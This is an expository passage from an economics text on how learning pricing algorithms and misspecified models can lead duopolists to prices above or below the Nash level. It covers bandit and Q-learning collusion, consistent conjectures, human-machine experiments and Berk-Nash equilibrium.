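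Partial information can push prices below the Nash level. Suppose a small seller observes a large seller's price but not a second small seller's. The small sellers' price experiments have a correlation of 0.3 with each other and 0.7 with the large seller's. Once the regression accounts for the large seller's price, the coefficient linking the small sellers is (0.3 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = −0.37. The first small seller therefore acts as if the second cuts its price whenever the first raises its own, although every pair of experiments is positively correlated.

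According to Baek and colleagues, two recent papers find that other links between firms can also raise prices above Nash. Lin and Sarıtaç (2025) find this effect when exploration is correlated or when one firm's algorithm responds faster than the other's, and Yang and colleagues (2026) find it when sellers imitate each other's prices.

### Bandit algorithms and noise in demand

Correlation can also arise from the way an algorithm selects its experiments. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, study firms that use a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which treats each possible price as a lever on a slot machine with an unknown average payout. Their algorithm, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", gives price k the index

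average profit at price k + √(2 ln t / n_k),

where t is the period and n_k is the number of times the firm has charged that price. It always picks the price with the highest index. The square root is a bonus for prices that the firm has rarely tried. A monopolist using this rule would eventually find its best price without assuming any particular demand curve. Each duopolist uses it as if it were a monopolist, and so treats the effect of its rival's price as noise.

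In the simulations, demand is 0.48 − 0.9p_i + 0.6p_j, so the Nash price is 0.40 and the joint-monopoly price is 0.80. The firms choose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00 in each of two million periods. They use a version of the rule that adjusts the bonus to the observed variance and drops prices that look clearly inferior. Hansen and colleagues add to profit a random term between −1/δ and 1/δ, and call δ the signal-to-noise ratio. The table gives medians over 500 simulations, except for the column that counts simulations.

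| Signal-to-noise ratio | Price of a monopolist selling both goods | Duopoly price | Simulations with the two prices within 0.01 | Duopolist's profit as a share of the best possible against its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 3% | 95% |
| 1/2.5 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 7% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 25% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 54% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 69% | 81% |

As the noise falls, the firms' prices move closer together and rise towards the joint-monopoly price. Two firms fitting regressions in this market would need a perceived slope of about 0.93 to charge 0.75. The noise doesn't have to be tiny for prices to rise this way. At a ratio of 10, it can still add or subtract 0.1, compared with a Nash profit of 0.144.

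Hansen and colleagues describe the duopoly prices in the noisiest markets as statistically indistinguishable from Nash. But the monopolist's median price at that noise level is only 0.66. The duopoly and monopoly medians each lie between the correct price for that market and the middle of the permitted range, as one would expect if the algorithms had not finished learning.

To test whether correlation causes the high prices, Hansen and colleagues changed the algorithms. In one test, both firms used ε-greedy, a rule that usually charges the price with the best average profit but picks one at random 1 per cent of the time. The median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. When one firm used UCB and the other instantly matched its price, the duopoly price was almost the same as the monopolist's.

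They also prove a result for two prices and no noise, which can be illustrated in the running example with prices of 1.667 and 1.083. Each firm earns 0.833 if both charge the high price and 0.731 if both charge the low one. If they charge different prices, the cheaper firm earns 1.174 and the other 0.153. An untried price has an infinite index, so each firm tries both prices in the first two periods. If they try them in the same order, both record 0.833 for the high price and 0.731 for the low. If they try them in opposite orders, both record 0.153 for the high price and 1.174 for the low. Either way, the two algorithms have identical records, and since nothing in the rule or the market is random, they pick the same price in every later period. From then on, the high price always earns 0.833 and the low price 0.731. Any early mismatches count for less and less, and the share of periods at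 the low price falls to zero.

In the online appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) explain the link to regression with two limiting cases, in which each firm fits a straight demand line to its own prices and sales. If past prices are perfectly correlated, the estimated own-price effect is B − C, and the firm charges A/(2(B − C)), the joint-monopoly price. If they are uncorrelated, the estimate is B, the firm charges its best reply to the rival's average price, and the two firms settle at A/(2B − C), the Nash price. (The perfectly correlated case also requires the two prices to move by equal amounts.)

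Hansen and colleagues call this intuition "not fully consistent" because it takes the correlation of past prices as given, even though the firms' own algorithms produced it. The objection applies to the bandit algorithms they study and to firms that stop experimenting, but not to firms that use regression and never stop experimenting. Those firms' intended prices eventually settle, so only the correlation between their experiments remains.

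The appendix also varies the noise over time. Shrinking noise strengthened the effect and growing noise weakened it. At an initial ratio of 10, growing noise brought the median duopoly price down to 0.53. Hansen and colleagues infer that experiments matter most early on, when the firms have little data.

Hansen and colleagues have weaker evidence from real markets. They examined the correlation between the top two sellers' prices for 830 products on Amazon. The correlations clustered near 0 and near 1, and products with steadier demand, judged by the flow of new reviews, had higher correlations and higher relative prices. That fits the theory, but shared costs could also make prices move together, and the data don't show which algorithms the sellers used. The researchers don't claim that their mechanism is the only explanation.

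### How much randomness is enough

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, extend the two-price result to other bandit algorithms. They measure how often the rival matches a firm's price. With the two prices above and the same matching rate at both, the high price looks better only if the firms' prices match more than 91 per cent of the time. If each firm uses both prices equally often, that requires a correlation above 0.82 between their choices. When the covariance of the firms' choices is zero or negative, the low price looks better whatever the payoffs.

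The outcome therefore depends on the algorithm. Two firms with the same deterministic algorithm always end up at the high price. Two ε-greedy firms that never reduce their experimentation always learn that the low price is better. If the firms experiment at random and then stop, either outcome is possible, but the high price quickly becomes unlikely as the random phase gets longer. For the payoffs above, Douglas and colleagues' approximation gives the high price a probability of about 4 per cent after 10 random periods and 0.1 per cent after 20.

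A firm facing a stable market would earn more, though, by phasing out its price experiments than by randomizing permanently. A firm that thought it was alone in the market would therefore not choose the algorithms that reliably avoid high prices.

Independent experiments may not be enough either, if the algorithm gives too much weight to recent results. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies ε-greedy Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and updates only the estimate for the action just taken. While both firms charge the high price, occasional experiments make the low price look profitable. One firm switches to it, the other soon follows, and both find it less profitable than they had estimated. Neither has tried the high price much in the meantime, so their estimates of its value still reflect what they earned when both charged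 it, and they go back to it. The cycle repeats, and the firms spend most of their time at the high price. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling" because the estimates become correlated even though the experiments are independent.

This seems to contradict the finding that ε-greedy firms compete. The likely reason is the gain, which is the weight given to each new result. Hansen and colleagues and Douglas and colleagues use plain averages, in which each new result counts for less than the one before. Banchio and Mantegazza use a fixed learning rate, so a short run of joint moves can always outweigh older evidence. They show that the cycles disappear if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for example by also calculating what the other price would have earned.

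### Can firms safely price as monopolists?

The market-response hypothesis is that firms can each set prices as if they were monopolists and still arrive at a competitive equilibrium. One argument for it is that a firm's sales already reflect what its rivals charge. If the rivals' prices are steady, they only shift the firm's demand curve up or down, and a firm that varies its own price independently will still measure the slope correctly.

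Meylahn and den Boer (2022), in *Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly*, support the hypothesis, although their aim was to build an algorithm that colludes when both firms use it. The algorithm relies on a Kiefer–Wolfowitz recursion, a form of stochastic approximation that searches for a maximum by comparing noisy results at slightly different points. They prove that prices converge to the level that maximises the firms' joint revenue if both firms gain from this, and to a competitive equilibrium otherwise. Their proof of convergence to the competitive equilibrium assumes that both firms use a monopolist's model of demand, which is misspecified. Against a rival that follows certain other pricing strategies, the algorithm converges to the best reply to that rival's eventual price.

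The condition that both firms gain matters when they differ in size. Suppose firm 2 is much smaller than firm 1 and would sell 0.2 if both goods were free, with the rest of the running example unchanged. Joint revenue would be highest at prices of 1.118 and 0.882. Firm 2 would earn 0.088 at those prices, compared with 0.098 at the Nash prices of 0.610 and 0.313, so the algorithm would settle at the Nash prices.

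Small price changes lead the firms to the Nash price if they make them separately and to the joint-monopoly price if they make them together. If one firm in the running example raises its price slightly while the other's stays fixed, its revenue changes at the rate A − 2Bp_i + Cp_j, which is zero at the Nash price. If both firms start from a common price p and raise it together, each firm's revenue changes at the rate A − 2(B − C)p. This rate is 0.538 at the Nash price, so both firms would conclude that they should charge more, and they would stop only at the joint-monopoly price of 1.667.

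The market-response hypothesis therefore holds for regression-based firms whose experiments are permanent and independent, as Wu and Zeevi also prove for linear demand. It can fail if the experiments are correlated or fade. Even then, firms that end up with high prices haven't agreed to anything, and neither would punish the other for cutting its price. Meylahn and den Boer's firms, by contrast, run an algorithm designed to find prices that maximize joint revenue. Meylahn and den Boer note that sharing demand information makes such collusion easier.

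### Algorithms that remember past prices

Some algorithms can learn to react to a rival's past behaviour, which makes it harder to tell why prices are high. Calvano and colleagues (2020) reported that Q-learning firms that condition on the previous period's prices learn to collude. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and prices recovered after several periods. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by renewed cooperation.

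Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) show in *Artificial Collusion* that non-collusive strategies can produce the same price pattern. In their two-price version of the model, many of the high prices came from firms that had not learned a reward-and-punishment scheme. Learning was also slow, taking between about 400,000 and several million periods in the original study.

*Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) shows that algorithms can, in theory, learn genuine punishment schemes. The algorithms have no model of their rivals. They repeatedly choose quantities, observe a shared state variable such as last period's market price, and learn which quantity to choose in each state to maximise long-run profit. As with least squares, an ordinary differential equation describes the path of learning, and an equilibrium can last only if it is stable under that equation.

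If the state is last period's price, the stability of the Nash equilibrium depends only on the one-period game. In the earlier version of the paper, Possnig (2023) explains that it depends on the slope of the firms' best replies, and that standard textbook markets with linear demand meet the condition for stability. With a richer state variable, the same equilibrium can become unstable when a change in one firm's output affects the next state strongly enough. In a simulation that started near the Nash equilibrium, the algorithms moved away from it and towards a collusive equilibrium, in which they produced little in one state and punished each other with high output in the other. Firms in that equilibrium do react to each other, unlike in the duopoly with correlated experiments, where a firm mistakes a coincidence of timing for a reaction.

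## When the rival really does respond

In Cho and Williams's duopoly, a firm that believes its rival responds to its price is wrong, because the rival chooses before seeing that price. Many real sellers can see a rival's price before setting their own. If one firm posts its price and the other then responds, the true slope of that response is not zero, and a well-informed firm would not charge the Nash price of the simultaneous game.

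### A leader and a follower

Suppose firm 1 sets its price, firm 2 sees it, and firm 2 then charges its best reply. That reply is (A + C p_1)/(2B), or 0.5 + 0.35p_1 in the running example, so the true slope is C/(2B) = 0.35. Firm 1's profit is

p_1(1 − p_1 + 0.7(0.5 + 0.35p_1)) = p_1(1.35 − 0.755p_1),

which is largest at 1.35/1.51 ≈ 0.894. The follower answers with 0.813. The leader earns 0.603 and the follower 0.661, both more than the 0.592 they would earn at the Nash price. The follower gains most because it undercuts the leader. Economists call this outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934.

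A leader with the reaction-function model can learn how the follower responds. The follower's reply is a straight line, which the model can represent exactly, and the line doesn't change because the follower isn't learning. The leader therefore faces the ordinary statistical problem of estimating a fixed relationship. As long as it keeps experimenting, its estimates approach an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 0.35, and its price approaches 0.894.

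The constant model works well when firms move simultaneously, but not for a leader, whose price affects the follower's. A leader that treats the follower's price as fixed settles at a price of 0.769 and earns about 2 per cent less profit than it could.

The follower would also be misled if it regressed the leader's price on its own price, because the regression can't show which firm is responding to the other. If the two firms' experiments were independent and of equal size, the follower would estimate a slope of 0.35/(1 + 0.35²) ≈ 0.31, even though the leader had already set its price and could not respond.

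The estimated slope also depends on how long firm 1 keeps each price. Suppose both firms set prices at the same moment, but firm 2 responds to the price firm 1 charged one period earlier. If firm 1 draws a new experiment every period, its current deviation is unrelated to firm 2's current price, and its regression gives a slope of zero. If firm 1 keeps each price for k periods, firm 2's price reflects it in all but the first. The estimated slope is then 0.35(k − 1)/k, which is 0.175 for two periods and 0.315 for ten. This is also firm 2's true average response over the k periods, so it is the right slope for a firm maximizing profit over them.

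### Consistent conjectures

If both firms can respond, each needs a belief about the other's response, and that response depends on what the other believes. A firm with perceived slope s_i charges

p_i = (A + C p_j)/(2B − C s_i),

so when its rival's price rises by one unit, it raises its own by C/(2B − C s_i). A firm that expects to be followed reacts more strongly itself.

Bresnahan (1981), in *Duopoly models with consistent conjectures*, proposed a condition to pin these beliefs down: the slope that each firm believes in must equal the slope of its rival's actual reaction function. Bresnahan analysed only firms that choose quantities. Müller and Normann (2005), in *Conjectural Variations and Evolutionary Stability*, apply the condition to prices as well. For the duopoly it requires

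s_1 = C/(2B − C s_2) and s_2 = C/(2B − C s_1).

Multiplying both equations out and subtracting one from the other shows that the two slopes must be equal. The common slope s then solves Cs² − 2Bs + C = 0, which gives

s = (B − √(B² − C²))/C ≈ 0.408.

The other root, 2.45, is ruled out because a firm has no best price once the slope reaches 1.43. Putting the smaller root into the formula for p(s) gives a price of A/(B − C + √(B² − C²)) ≈ 0.986, at which each firm earns 0.694.

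One can also reach this slope step by step. A firm that expects no response from its rival has a reaction slope of 0.35. A firm that expects its rival to respond with a slope of 0.35 has a slope of 0.399, and a firm that expects 0.399 has a slope of 0.407. The sequence converges to 0.408.

Unlike the belief behind the joint-monopoly price, the belief at 0.986 correctly describes how the rival would respond to a different price if it saw one. But if the firms choose simultaneously and experiment independently, they never observe that response, and their regressions bring the estimated slope back to zero.

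### Is there time to react?

Consistent conjectures attracted heavy criticism because firms that play a game once, with simultaneous moves, have no time to react to each other, so there are no reactions for their beliefs to be right or wrong about. Leppänen (2017), in *Evolutionarily stable conjectures and other regarding preferences in duopoly games*, summarises the complaint as an objection to forcing a dynamic process into a static framework. Müller and Normann quote Andrew Daughety, who objected that no model using a conjecture explains how firms come to hold it, and Louis Makowski, who called conjectures "a-rational" because attempts to derive them from rationality alone had failed.

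The solution may also not be unique. The slope of 0.408 is the only solution when reaction functions are straight lines, but *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) shows that every outcome satisfies the more general definition Bresnahan published in 1983.

Some economists replied that the static model is a shortcut for a game that unfolds over time. Luís Cabral showed in 1995 that for infinitely repeated quantity competition with linear demand, whatever weight firms give to future profits, some conjecture in the static model reproduces the output of the best equilibrium the firms can sustain. The repeated game gives firms time to react. But as Müller and Normann point out, Cabral's result doesn't explain where the conjectures come from. The firms in his model also care about future profits, unlike the learners in the duopoly.

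Müller and Normann's own reply is evolutionary. Each firm has a fixed conjecture and prices optimally given that conjecture, and more profitable conjectures spread through a large population of firms that meet in pairs. In the running example, if every firm has slope 0, each earns 0.592. A newcomer with slope 0.35 that meets one of these firms ends up charging the leader's price and earns 0.603, so its conjecture spreads. Once all firms have slope 0.408, no other conjecture does better. A firm that reverted to slope 0 would earn 0.675 instead of 0.694. Dixon and Somma (2003), in *The evolution of consistent conjectures*, obtain a similar result for firms that choose quantities of an identical good and have rising marginal costs. In their model, selection by profit eliminates all conjectures on a fine grid except those close to the consistent one.

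This argument explains the beliefs without assuming that firms are clever, but it still requires a rival that reacts. Müller and Normann assume that two firms know each other's conjectures when they meet and price accordingly, so a newcomer's slope can influence its rival's price. The result also depends on the population being large. In a market with only two firms, where success means earning more than the other, slope 0 would win because the firm that reverted to it would earn 0.675 while its rival earned 0.603. Leppänen finds that evolution no longer selects the consistent conjecture if firms care about each other's profits, out of either altruism or spite.

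Laboratory evidence for consistent conjectures is weak. In *An Experimental Test of the Consistent-Conjectures Hypothesis*, Holt (1982) had 24 students choose quantities in pairs, using a table that showed the profit from every combination. For identical goods and constant costs, the consistent slope is −1, meaning each seller expects the other to cut output by one unit for every unit the seller adds. That belief leads to a total output of 24 and no economic profit, compared with an output of 16 at the Nash equilibrium and 12 under collusion. The pairs played for 13 periods, and Holt then paired 16 of the students again for nine more. The average and median totals finished between 14 and 16, and no pair finished above 21.

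Holt's test is a hard one for the theory because consistent conjectures leave both firms worse off than at the Nash equilibrium in quantity competition, whereas they leave both better off in price competition. The results were closer to the prediction in an earlier price experiment that Holt re-examined. Twelve pairs of students charged 19.5 on average, when the consistent price was 19.2, the Nash price 17 or 18, and the joint-monopoly price 23. But partial collusion would produce the same average, and Holt considered the predictions too close together for a good test, since the experimenters allowed only whole-number prices.

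### Machines that estimate a person's response

A response is easier to study when the experimenter controls one of the players. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) ran three experiments, each with 20 people recruited online. Each participant moved a cursor to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height was the participant's cost, which depended on the cursor position h and on a number m that a machine chose and the participant never saw. The machine had a different cost to minimise, ½m² + h² − hm. The table gives the theoretical outcomes, with costs calculated from the two cost functions.

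| Outcome | Person's action h | Machine's action m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads, machine follows | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In one experiment, the machine adjusted m by gradient descent on its own cost, at speeds that varied between trials. When it held m fixed at −0.2, people chose actions close to the Nash equilibrium. When it adjusted almost instantly, so that m always equaled h, they moved to the leader's action of 0.2. Participants didn't need a theory of the machine, because the bar showed them the cost of each cursor position after the machine had responded.

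In another experiment, the machine estimated the person's reaction slope. It followed the rule m = Lh for 20 seconds, then added a small constant to the rule for another 20 seconds. It then divided the change in the person's median action by the change in its own, which is equivalent to fitting a regression line through two points. The machine then switched to the value of L that would be best if the person kept that slope, and repeated the procedure ten times.

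In theory, the first estimate is −0.2, which leads the machine to raise L from 1 to 1.17. The person's slope then becomes −0.35, L rises to 1.26, and the process converges to consistent conjectures, where the person's slope is −0.54 and L is 1.35. The machine's estimates did not differ significantly from these predictions in any round, although a sample of 20 could miss moderate differences. The slopes moved significantly from the leader-follower outcome towards consistent conjectures, but the shift in the actions was not significant.

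This left the machine worse off, even though its estimates were accurate. In theory, its cost more than doubles, from 0.020 to 0.043, while the person's falls. The machine made the same omission as the duopolists by treating the other player's slope as fixed, although that slope changed each time the machine revised its own rule.

The machine in the remaining experiment avoided the mistake without estimating a slope. It tried two nearby values of L, let the person respond to each, and moved L towards the one that gave it the lower cost. After ten rounds, its cost was not significantly different from the lowest possible, and people's actions had moved towards 0, the machine's preferred point. The machine had learned to choose the rule that determined how the bar behaved, while participants were still minimising the bar.

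A follower in the pricing game could do the same by choosing a rule instead of a price. If it committed to matching the leader's price, the leader's best price would be 1.667, and the follower would earn 0.833 instead of 0.661. But it would have to keep to the rule even when it could earn more that period by undercutting the leader.

When the two players want the same thing, a machine can use the person's responses to find the optimum without observing the shared cost. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) tested such a machine in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*. It starts with an estimate of where the minimum lies, then varies its action with the person's. If the estimate is wrong, the person shifts the cursor to pull the machine's action towards a better point, and the machine moves its estimate in that direction. In the simplest version, the error in the machine's action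 should in theory halve in each round after the first. The estimates converged to the minimum in experiments with 140 people, 80 of them in the simplest version. The researchers prescribed the cost, as in the earlier experiments, so the results don't show that the method works when people have goals of their own.

### Cournot markets with 1,200 periods

People can also come to respond to each other in ways that no best-reply calculation would produce. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) had 72 students choose quantities in markets of two or three. The students played 1,200 four-second periods and changed partners every 400 periods. They didn't know how profits depended on quantities, but after each period they saw what everyone in their market had produced and earned.

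| | Two firms: median quantity | Two firms: median profit | Three firms: median quantity | Three firms: median profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods 1–50 | 4.54 | 23.7 | 3.46 | 16.5 |
| Periods 1–400 | 3.17 | 35.5 | 3.11 | 18.7 |
| Periods 401–800 | 0.57 | 63.1 | 2.74 | 21.2 |
| Periods 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 68.5 | 2.08 | 26.7 |
| Prediction: perfect competition | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Prediction: Nash equilibrium | 3 | 40 | 2.67 | 23.3 |
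| Prediction: full collusion | 0.1 | 69 | 0.1 | 49 |

Earlier experiments of this kind lasted about 50 periods and found highly competitive markets. These markets were also highly competitive at first, but quantities then fell past the Nash level without levelling off there. Pairs ended close to full collusion, while groups of three moved only part of the way toward it.

Friedman and colleagues estimated which rules the students followed. At first they copied whoever had earned the most. Since all firms in a market receive the same price, the top earner was the firm producing the most, so copying pushed output up. Later they moved towards the others' quantities regardless of profit. They also tended to continue a change that had raised their profit and to reverse one that had lowered it. When firms stay close together and cut output at the same time, all their profits rise, so they all keep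 cutting. Similarly, two firms that raise their prices together stop only at the joint-monopoly price.

The students never learned their best replies. In a paid quiz afterwards, very few knew that the best reply to the Nash quantity was the Nash quantity. But a student who believed that the others would match any change was roughly right, because they did so within a few periods. This belief corresponds to a perceived slope of 1, far from the −1 that Holt derived for quantity competition with constant costs. Bresnahan's condition assumes that rivals respond by maximising profit given their conjectures, but these rivals responded by matching. Most students did know that they could gain by breaking away from full collusion. Cooperation broke down towards the end of a block, when the others had little time left to respond.

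## Berk-Nash equilibrium, for models that cannot be right

A firm with the reaction-function model can learn that its rival follows with a slope of 0.35, or that the rival doesn't follow at all, because its model allows for both. Other firms use models that exclude the truth. For example, a firm might take its customers' price sensitivity from an old market study and use new sales data only to update its estimate of market size. If the study was wrong, the firm will keep using the wrong price sensitivity no matter how much sales data it collects.

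Such a firm can still settle at a Berk-Nash equilibrium, where it acts on the best-fitting belief its model allows. "Berk" refers to Robert Berk, a statistician who worked out in 1966 what Bayesian learners come to believe when their model excludes the truth.

### Measuring fit

The definition in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* starts from the true probability distribution of what a firm observes, such as its sales, at each price it might charge, given how its rival behaves. The firm doesn't know this distribution. It has a subjective model, which is a set of candidate distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a candidate is from the truth:

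K(θ) = E[ln(true probability of the observation / its probability under θ)],

where E averages over what the firm observes at the prices it actually charges. K is zero if θ predicts exactly the right distribution at those prices, and positive otherwise. Prices that the firm never charges carry no weight.

The firms' prices are a Berk-Nash equilibrium if each firm can hold a belief such that

(a) its price maximises its expected profit given that belief, and

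(b) the belief puts weight only on the values of θ with the smallest K.

The definition becomes that of Nash equilibrium if condition (b) instead requires beliefs to be correct (*Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, 2022).

Esponda and Pouzo use coin tosses to show why K is the right measure for a Bayesian. K measures how fast evidence builds up against a candidate. Suppose a coin is fair, but an observer considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as possible probabilities of heads. The values of K for these candidates are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, and the observer becomes ever more certain of 0.6, which has the smallest K. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds of 0.6 against 0.3 have risen by a factor of about 800.

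A firm's belief determines its price, which affects which belief fits best, whereas the observer's belief has no effect on how the coin lands. In equilibrium, the firm's belief leads it to set a price at which that same belief fits best.

### Normal errors and least squares

Suppose a firm believes that its sales q are normally distributed around a forecast m_θ(p), with the same variance v at every price. The logarithm of the normal density contains the squared forecast error, so

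K(θ) = E[(q − m_θ(p))²]/(2v) + terms that don't depend on θ.

The θ with the smallest K therefore also has the smallest mean squared forecast error, so it is the θ that least squares finds in an unlimited sample. This holds even if the true errors are not normal, as long as their variance is finite. Rest points of least-squares learning are thus Berk-Nash equilibria of firms that believe the errors are normal with fixed variance.

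If the firm instead believes that the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, the best fit is a median regression. An income tax example in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* shows how much the details of a wrong model can matter. Suppose a worker's effort x costs x²/2 and yields an income z that equals x plus a small symmetric shock, and the tax on z is 0.1z². The best effort is 0.833. One worker wrongly believes that the tax is a fixed share of income, with errors proportional to income. This worker's best fit is the average tax rate, which is half the marginal rate, so the worker chooses an effort of 0.909. Another worker wrongly believes that the tax is a straight line with an intercept and errors of fixed variance. Least squares gives this worker the right slope at the income actually earned, so the worker chooses the optimal effort of 0.833 despite having the wrong model.

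### Two firms with a fixed demand slope

In the duopoly, suppose each firm believes that its sales are α − b p_i plus noise. It is certain of the slope b and estimates only α, the intercept. The firm charges α/(2b). After each period, it adds b p_i back to its sales and averages the results, so its best-fitting intercept is

α = A − (B − b)p_i + C p_j.

Setting 2b p_i equal to this intercept gives

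(b + B)p_i = A + C p_j.

If both firms use the same b, subtracting one firm's equation from the other's shows that they charge the same price, which is

p = A/(b + B − C).

| Believed slope b | Price | Profit per firm | True best reply to a rival at that price | Profit from switching to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (B − C) | 1.667 | 0.833 | 1.083 | 1.174 |
| 0.5 | 1.250 | 0.781 | 0.938 | 0.879 |
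| 1 (B) | 0.769 | 0.592 | 0.769 | 0.592 |
| 1.5 | 0.556 | 0.463 | 0.694 | 0.482 |

Firms that know the true slope reach the Nash price. Firms that underestimate how many customers a price rise drives away charge more than the Nash price, and at b = B − C they charge the joint-monopoly price. Firms that overestimate this loss charge less than the Nash price.

If both firms start at the Nash price with b = 0.5, each sells 0.769, estimates an intercept of 1.154 and raises its price to 1.154. It then expects to sell 0.577 but sells 0.654, because its rival has also raised its price. Each firm concludes that the market is larger than it thought and raises its price again. Prices approach 1.25, where each firm sells as much as it expects.

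A fixed slope of b has the same effect as a fixed perceived slope of (B − b)/C in the reaction-function model, so these prices belong to the family p(s). With the slope fixed, price experiments no longer rule out any of these prices.

A firm can profit from believing the wrong slope when its rival knows the true one. If it believes b = 0.755, it ends up with the price and profit of the leader in the sequential game. But if it believes b is only 0.5, it earns 0.579, less than at the Nash price.

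### Why experiments don't help

Suppose both firms have settled at 1.25 with b = 0.5. When firm 1 experiments with a price of 1.30, it expects to sell 0.600 but sells 0.575 on average. At 1.20 it expects to sell 0.650 but sells 0.675 on average. As before, a regression on 100 periods would be enough to show that the slope is wrong.

The firm can't use this evidence because it estimates only the intercept, and the errors of −0.025 and +0.025 cancel out in that estimate.

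The mean squared forecast error contains the same evidence. At the best-fitting intercept it is

(B − b)²σ² + C²σ²,

or 0.000625 + 0.001225 when σ = 0.05. The first term, about a third of the total, comes from the wrong slope, and no intercept can reduce it. Larger experiments make the fit worse but leave the price at 1.25. Correlated experiments don't change the price either, because the firm's estimate depends only on averages.

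A firm that estimates the slope without experimenting can also end up with a wrong one. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies a single Bayesian who estimates the intercept and slope of a line. The Bayesian's model allows the true values, and its action is a smooth function of its current belief. The paper proves that for almost every true line, the estimated slope converges to a wrong value with probability 1, provided that the action responds to changes in the estimated slope that leave the forecast at the current action unchanged.

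A monopolist meets this condition. If it comes to believe its demand curve is steeper but expects the same sales at its current price, it will cut that price. As its belief settles, the price moves less and produces less evidence about the slope, so the belief moves even less. The error therefore never disappears, as when experiments fade too fast. Steady experiments would let the monopolist learn the slope, but the firm with a fixed slope would also have to change its model.

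### Comparison with other equilibrium concepts

In the running example, whether the equilibrium concepts give the same outcome depends on what the firms estimate and whether they experiment. The experiments in the table are independent.

| Firms' model and data | Berk-Nash price | Self-confirming? | Nash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope fixed at 1, experiments | 0.769 | Yes | Yes |
| Slope fixed at 0.5, no experiments | 1.250 | Yes | No |
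| Slope fixed at 0.5, experiments | 1.250 | No | No |
| Both coefficients estimated, experiments | 0.769 | Yes | Yes |

The two middle rows differ because only a firm that experiments sees its sales at prices where its forecasts are wrong.

Whether a model contains the truth can depend on what the other players do. In an example from *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than the public expected, but the government believes that any rise in inflation lowers it. As long as the public's expectation stays constant, unemployment is a straight-line function of actual inflation, which the government's regression can represent exactly. Every Berk-Nash equilibrium in this example is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the government's theory is wrong. The error starts to matter when the public's expectations change.

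Macroeconomists, including George Evans, Seppo Honkapohja and William Branch, use a related concept called restricted-perceptions equilibrium. People forecast with a regression that leaves out something relevant, and their forecasts affect the outcome. In equilibrium, their forecast errors are uncorrelated with the variables in the regression. Suppose weather with long wet and dry spells affects the price in Bray's market, and people forecast with a simple average. Their forecasts will be right on average, but anyone who looked at last season's weather could predict the errors.

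The condition on the errors is the one that defines a least-squares fit. A restricted-perceptions equilibrium is therefore also a Berk-Nash equilibrium if people believe in normal errors of fixed variance and act optimally on their forecasts. The duopoly price of 1.25 is both. If the omitted variables wouldn't have improved the forecasts, the outcome is an ordinary rational-expectations equilibrium. Berk-Nash equilibrium is the more general concept because it also covers models that aren't regressions, and it specifies what agents believe about the effects of their own actions. (Williams applies the same condition on errors but calls the result self-confirming. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* notes that macroeconomists sometimes use that term for misspecified models as well.)

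### Whether learning converges

The two firms with a fixed slope reach their equilibrium. The mean dynamics of their intercepts are linear, with eigenvalues −(b + B − C)/(2b) for errors the firms share and −(b + B + C)/(2b) for opposite errors. Both are negative for any positive b because B exceeds C. At b = 0.5 they are −0.8 and −2.2. With a gain of 1/t, prices converge with probability 1 from any starting belief. The firms need no cap on their estimates because b never changes.

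In general, *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* proves only that if behaviour settles, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Behaviour may never settle. In an example that Yaw Nyarko introduced in 1991, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10 and sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The line through these points is 42 − 4p, where p is the price, but in Esponda and Pouzo's version the monopolist considers only lines with intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from −3.5 to −3.

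If the monopolist always charged 2, the best-fitting line would be 40 − 3p. It would then expect to earn 100 at the high price and 68 at the low one, so it would switch. If it always charged 10, the low price would look more profitable under every best-fitting line. In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, it charges 10 in one period out of 36 and believes demand is 40 − 3.33p, so it expects to earn 66.7 at either price. The low price actually earns 68 and the high price 20. Its average revenue is still 66.7, as it expects, so it can't detect the mistake from its total revenue.

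Nyarko showed that the price never converges. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) instead tracks how often an agent has taken each action. These frequencies determine which belief fits best, and hence what the agent does next. With a gain of 1/t, the frequencies approximately follow a differential inclusion, which is like a differential equation but can allow several directions of movement at one point, because an agent that is indifferent between two actions might take either. For the monopolist, the share of periods at the high price rises when it is below 1/36 and falls when it is above, so it converges to 1/36 even though the monopolist keeps switching prices.

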